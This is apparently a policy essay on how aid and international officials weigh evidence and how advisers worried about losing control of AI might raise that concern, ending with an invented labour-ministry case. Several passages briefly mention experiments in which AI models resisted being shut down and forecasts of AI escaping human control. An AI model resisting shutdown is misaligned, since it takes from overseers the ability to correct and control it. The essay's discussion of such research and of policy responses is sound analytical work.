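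Nobody can calculate the variance of a forecast that AI will escape human control by 2035, so officials cannot use the formula to decide how much weight to give it. If officials overlook uncertainty when a chart displays it, they will probably also overlook it when an adviser describes it in words, and some would treat a speculative scenario as a prediction. A warning is also bad news, which Vivalt and Coville's respondents tended to underweight. But their result concerned the benefits of aid programmes and may not apply to dangers.

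A partial remedy is to report a study's sample size instead of the equivalent statistical range, because people responded better to uncertainty presented this way. An adviser can do this for experiments on AI, for example by stating how many models researchers tested and how many resisted shutdown, but a forecast for 2035 has no sample size to report.

Officials may also want evidence from places like their own. Nakajima (2021) asked education officials in the United States to choose between descriptions of studies. The officials preferred large studies and studies from school districts like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational research. If health officials share these preferences, those in Accra may see little relevance in a shutdown test at a company in San Francisco, however careful the test was.

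### Charged subjects and frightening words

Strong opinions can also distort how officials read evidence. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and of Britain's aid ministry at the time, the Department for International Development (DFID). Some staff saw a table of results for a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a higher minimum wage on poor people's incomes. Both groups had to say which conclusion the table supported.

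The researchers had chosen numbers that are easy to misread in a hurry. In an invented example, 200 of 300 patients who used a cream got better, as did 100 of 125 who did not. More users than non-users recovered, but the recovery rate was 67 per cent with the cream and 80 per cent without it.

When the table was about skin cream, 65 per cent of staff answered correctly, but only 45 per cent did when it was about the minimum wage, which is worse than guessing. When the numbers contradicted their views, people with strong views on inequality scored six or seven percentage points lower than people in the middle. That difference is too small to explain the whole 20-point drop, some of which may be because the minimum wage text was more complicated.

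AGI is also a charged subject, with one camp suspecting hype and the other complacency. The minimum wage table had a right answer, whereas a long-range question gives officials even more room to see what they already believe. An adviser should therefore not expect one more experiment to settle the matter in a committee.

Banuri and colleagues also asked staff to choose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One treatment would certainly save 4,000, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 22 per cent chose the gamble. When the same options were worded in terms of deaths, 65 per cent chose the gamble.

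Advocates often describe loss of control in terms of catastrophe because they expect fear to make governments careful. This experiment suggests that talk of losses can also make officials more willing to gamble, perhaps by racing to build a safe system before a rival builds a dangerous one. The comparison is loose because nobody knows the odds with AI. But an adviser could describe the same options to officials both as what people might lose and as what they might keep, and see whether the officials' choice changes.

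In a follow-up at a DFID retreat, 81 economists answered the questions alone, and most later answered again in pairs. Accuracy on the minimum wage table rose by 12 per cent after discussion, although having seen the question before may have helped. Discussion did not reduce the effect of wording on the disease question. According to a World Bank brief, it completely removed another bias, the habit of continuing a project because of money already spent. Discussion seems to work when one person can show another a mistake. It is less promising for questions about loss of control of AI, where a committee may only average its members' opinions.

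### Brazilian mayors and a letter about taxes

The most encouraging evidence for advisers comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national confederation of municipalities. In one experiment, 764 officials, mostly mayors, could give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to see the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. About three-quarters changed their estimates after seeing a result, and they changed them more when the study was large. Unlike the people in Vivalt and Coville's survey, the officials did not respond more to good news than to bad.

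The other experiment measured what mayors did. The researchers invited a random half of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters, which make people more likely to pay. About 38 per cent of those invited came. After 15 to 24 months, 32 per cent of municipalities in the uninvited group were sending such letters, and attending the session had raised the likelihood by 10 percentage points.

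Here research changed policy as well as opinions, but the conditions were unusually good. The letters were cheap and simple, several trials had shown that they worked, a mayor could order them without anyone else's consent, and the mayors' own organisation sent the invitation. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without any research might have worked as well.

Advocates of work on AI control have no tested remedy to offer. The closest they can come is a small measure that makes sense under several forecasts, such as a duty to report incidents or a contract that lets a ministry switch off an AI agent. They may find it easier to copy the choice of host, since a small state's ambassador might listen more readily at a meeting of Caribbean or African governments than at one organised by an AI safety charity.

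In all four studies, the officials also already regarded the subject as their business, because the mayors collected taxes and the aid workers ran school programmes. Most long-range advocates still have to persuade officials of that. The studies therefore show how officials treat evidence on a question they already have, but provide little evidence about how they take up a new one.

### How outside experts get in

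Anyone can respond when an organisation invites written submissions, which makes this the fairest route onto the agenda and usually the weakest. The Global Dialogue received far more submissions than its co-chairs could discuss. A submission has a better chance of being used if it contains a sentence that a delegation can paste into a draft.

Expert groups offer more opportunity for influence. Members of the OECD's group on AI futures shaped a survey, commented on a report and met the national officials who would read it. But the organisation chooses whom to invite, and it may not reinvite an expert who embarrasses it.

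Briefings reach the most senior people but produce the fewest lasting results. Yi Zeng warned ministers of extinction in 2023, but they were under no obligation to act.

Drafting help is probably the most useful service an outside group can offer a small country. A mission with a handful of diplomats cannot follow AI on top of budgets, peacekeeping and climate talks. An outside group can explain what a clause means, suggest wording other states have already accepted and write the first version of a proposal. Since 2026 the UN has required concept notes with new proposals, which makes this help more useful. The ambassador still decides whether to use the text, but may not know who paid for it.

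Some experts go to work for the institution itself on secondment, which means their employer lends them to it for a time. The secretariat of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar arrangement, in which three people from the United Nations University help to draft and edit the panel's texts. To protect the panel's independence, they report to its members on content and to the university on administration. The panel also lists nine rapporteurs from five UN bodies, including three from UNESCO and two from ITU. These agencies have their own AI programmes, so advocates of long-range questions are not the only interested parties working close to the text.

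Other experts take permanent jobs in government. GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, records in its *Annual Report 2025* that people from its training programmes went on to the US Senate, Britain's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. It also planned a larger presence in Washington. A list of employers does not show what these people achieved there. A presence in Washington makes sense even for someone who mainly cares about the UN, because diplomats in New York take their instructions from their capitals.

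### Who pays for the advice

A few large funders have paid for much of the work on long-range AI risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. OpenAI has also paid for research on keeping superhuman AI systems safe. This funding covers AI safety in general, and probably only a small part went to advising international organisations. But it helps explain why a charity can offer a mission months of free help, which few universities could afford.

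The UN's panel has different backers. Its Preliminary Report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body set up by eBay's founder and his wife. The report says that without them the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities", but does not state how much each gave. Two staff members at the UN's office for digital technologies handle the secretariat's fundraising and logistics.

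The risk of relying on four donors is that if one loses interest, the panel may have to drop a meeting or a brief, and its staff know this when they plan the next year's work. Nothing in the report suggests that a donor tried to influence the panel, and its members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

### Does a small community define the risk?

Critics think that money and friendship have given a narrow group too much say over which AI dangers governments worry about. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a community rooted in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the distant future. It examines four activities that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasts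 of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions.

One account describes how a computer science student might join a university club, read a book on superintelligence, choose a career on the community's advice and then build language models for a company while following the community's forums. Members of the community now work in industry, universities and policy organisations. Large grants from the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX sped up the community's growth in 2022, before the exchange went bankrupt.

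Ahmed and colleagues use the term "epistemic community" more critically than Haas, from whom they take it. They think outsiders can't judge this community's claims to knowledge without understanding how it combines them with its moral convictions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related point that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths.

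The criticism matters most for how much weight to give agreement. If a forecaster, a charity director and a government adviser all expect AGI by 2030, but all learned to think about the subject on the same forums, an official who consults them has something closer to one opinion than three. The criticism does not show that this opinion is wrong. People outside the community can repeat an experiment in which a model resists being shut down, and the result does not depend on who paid for it.

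Demand-led research also follows money, as defenders can point out, since donors pay for much of the World Bank's analysis and the UN's work. That is a reason to scrutinise both kinds of research. But most of the Bank's donors are governments, which voters or rival parties can question about their spending, while a private foundation answers mainly to its founders and board.

A better reply is that people outside the community have come to share part of its concern. According to Bengio, most members of the UN's scientific panel cared more about present harms but still agreed to its warning about control. Their agreement is not wholly independent of the community, however, because one of the panel's statements on control is based on a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which helped to found the field. Tests by researchers with other funding and no ties to the community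 would be stronger support than more signatures.

### Four ways to advise a client

People who fear losing control of AI can still disagree about what an adviser should do when a client asks about something else.

One approach is for visiting experts to do only what the client government asked. The government has to defend its policies to its own public and knows its problems better than they do. If it suspects an expert of pursuing another cause, it may also distrust the advice it requested. This risk is greater with AI, because each camp expects the other to exaggerate. Doing only what was asked also keeps poorer countries' few officials from being diverted to foreign donors' worries.

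But the client's question often already contains a forecast, as in the World Bank's advice on adapting AI. An adviser who does not mention the forecast has usually assumed that AI will stay much as it is. The adviser's organisation normally helps to write the terms of reference, and can suggest a wider question before anyone signs them.

Advisers can deal with this by answering the client's question and stating the long-range assumption alongside the answer, much as the OECD did with its scenarios. The client gets a better answer and can see which recommendations would change if AI improved faster. Sceptics reply that an adviser who expects AGI will pick a dramatic scenario and that a busy minister will remember only that one. Vivalt and Coville's results make this a reasonable worry. Advisers would reduce the risk by using another organisation's published scenarios and giving the slow case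 equal space.

This method works better for questions about capability than for questions about control. The number of clerks who need retraining depends on what AI can do, and hardly at all on whether it would resist being switched off, so an adviser could follow the method perfectly for years without having a reason to raise loss of control.

Advocates who want more than this can first build demand among member states. Norway and Finland showed in 2026 that governments will ask for work on human control, and such a request can bring staff, money and a reason to return to the subject. Building demand is slow, however, and the demand may not be genuine. A charity could draft a small country's request for a study and then supply the expert who carries it out. Business associations and large countries also give smaller delegations ready-made text, so it would be unfair to hold only AI safety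 groups to a higher standard. It would be reasonable for all of them to disclose who wrote the first draft and who paid for it.

Campaigning openly from outside avoids that problem, since readers of the AGI panel's report could easily see what its members wanted. Campaigners can speak bluntly about dangers that a scientist with an official mandate has to describe more mildly, and they can keep a proposal ready for years. But officials have the least obligation to meet with them, and a public campaign can harden opinions on both sides. An expert known for campaigning may also struggle to get work as a neutral adviser.

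Different people can take different approaches, and so can one person in different roles. Bengio helped to lead a panel that avoids recommendations, and he also asked the Security Council for licensing of frontier AI. His request gives a government opposed to licensing an excuse to doubt the panel's findings. None of the four studies compares these approaches, so choosing between them is a matter of judgement.

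### A constructed case: jobs in one country

This case and its numbers are invented. An international organisation hires an adviser to assess how AI could affect jobs for the labour ministry of a country with 300,000 office workers. The ministry wants to know how many of their jobs AI could take over by 2031, and how to spend a budget that can pay to train 50,000 people. The adviser estimates that AI could take over 45,000 jobs if it stays roughly as capable as it is today, and 150,000 if AI agents keep improving at the recent rate.

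The adviser believes the largest risk is losing control of the AI agents that banks, power companies and ministries will come to rely on. The terms of reference do not mention this risk.

| Approach | What the report contains | What the adviser discloses | What stays out of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only what is asked | 45,000 jobs and a plan to retrain everyone affected | Data, method and the adviser's funding | The faster case and the worry about control |
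| Add the long-range assumption | Both figures, with a plan for each | Also where the faster forecast comes from and who disputes it | Control, unless a recommendation depends on it |
| Build demand first | What the ministry asked for | In a separate letter, that the adviser would like a government to request a study of control, and who would pay for help with drafting | The proposed request |
| Campaign openly | What the ministry asked for | Before signing, that the adviser campaigns on AI risk and will continue to do so | The campaign, which in turn does not use the ministry's name or data |

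The narrowest report could mislead the ministry on its own question. The budget covers everyone if 45,000 jobs are at risk, but only a third of workers if 150,000 are, and the ministry might then do better to keep some of the money for income support. The faster case therefore belongs in the report even if the adviser has no interest in long-range risk. It should not be the headline, because the ministry would then plan for one forecast without knowing that experts dispute it.

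A useful test is whether a recommendation would change if the assumption were wrong. Assumptions about the speed of AI progress easily meet this test. Assumptions about loss of control mostly don't, because they don't affect how many clerks need training or what they should learn. They would meet it if the adviser recommended that AI agents approve unemployment benefit claims. The report would then have to cover whether the ministry's staff could stop the agents and process claims by hand.

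The client might still want to hear what the adviser believes. A builder who sees a crack in the roof while repairing a kitchen would normally mention it. The comparison is imperfect because the owner can look at the crack, while experts disagree about whether this danger exists. A short signed letter, separate from the report, is therefore a suitable place for the adviser's concern. It should state what the adviser fears, what the evidence is, who disagrees and who funds the adviser's other work. The ministry can then ignore the letter and still trust the job figures.

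The studies of officials also suggest precautions for the report. The adviser could write both that 150,000 jobs might disappear and that 150,000 would remain, so that the wording does not push the minister either way. A colleague who doubts the faster forecast should read the draft and argue about it, since discussion can expose a misread table. The adviser could also propose an inexpensive measure that would help whether the faster or the slower forecast proves right, such as an annual count of the office jobs that employers have stopped filling.

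A labour ministry can do very little about the danger described in the letter, but it can pass the letter to the foreign ministry, which has a vote in the General Assembly and can ask for a study that the adviser had no authority to write.
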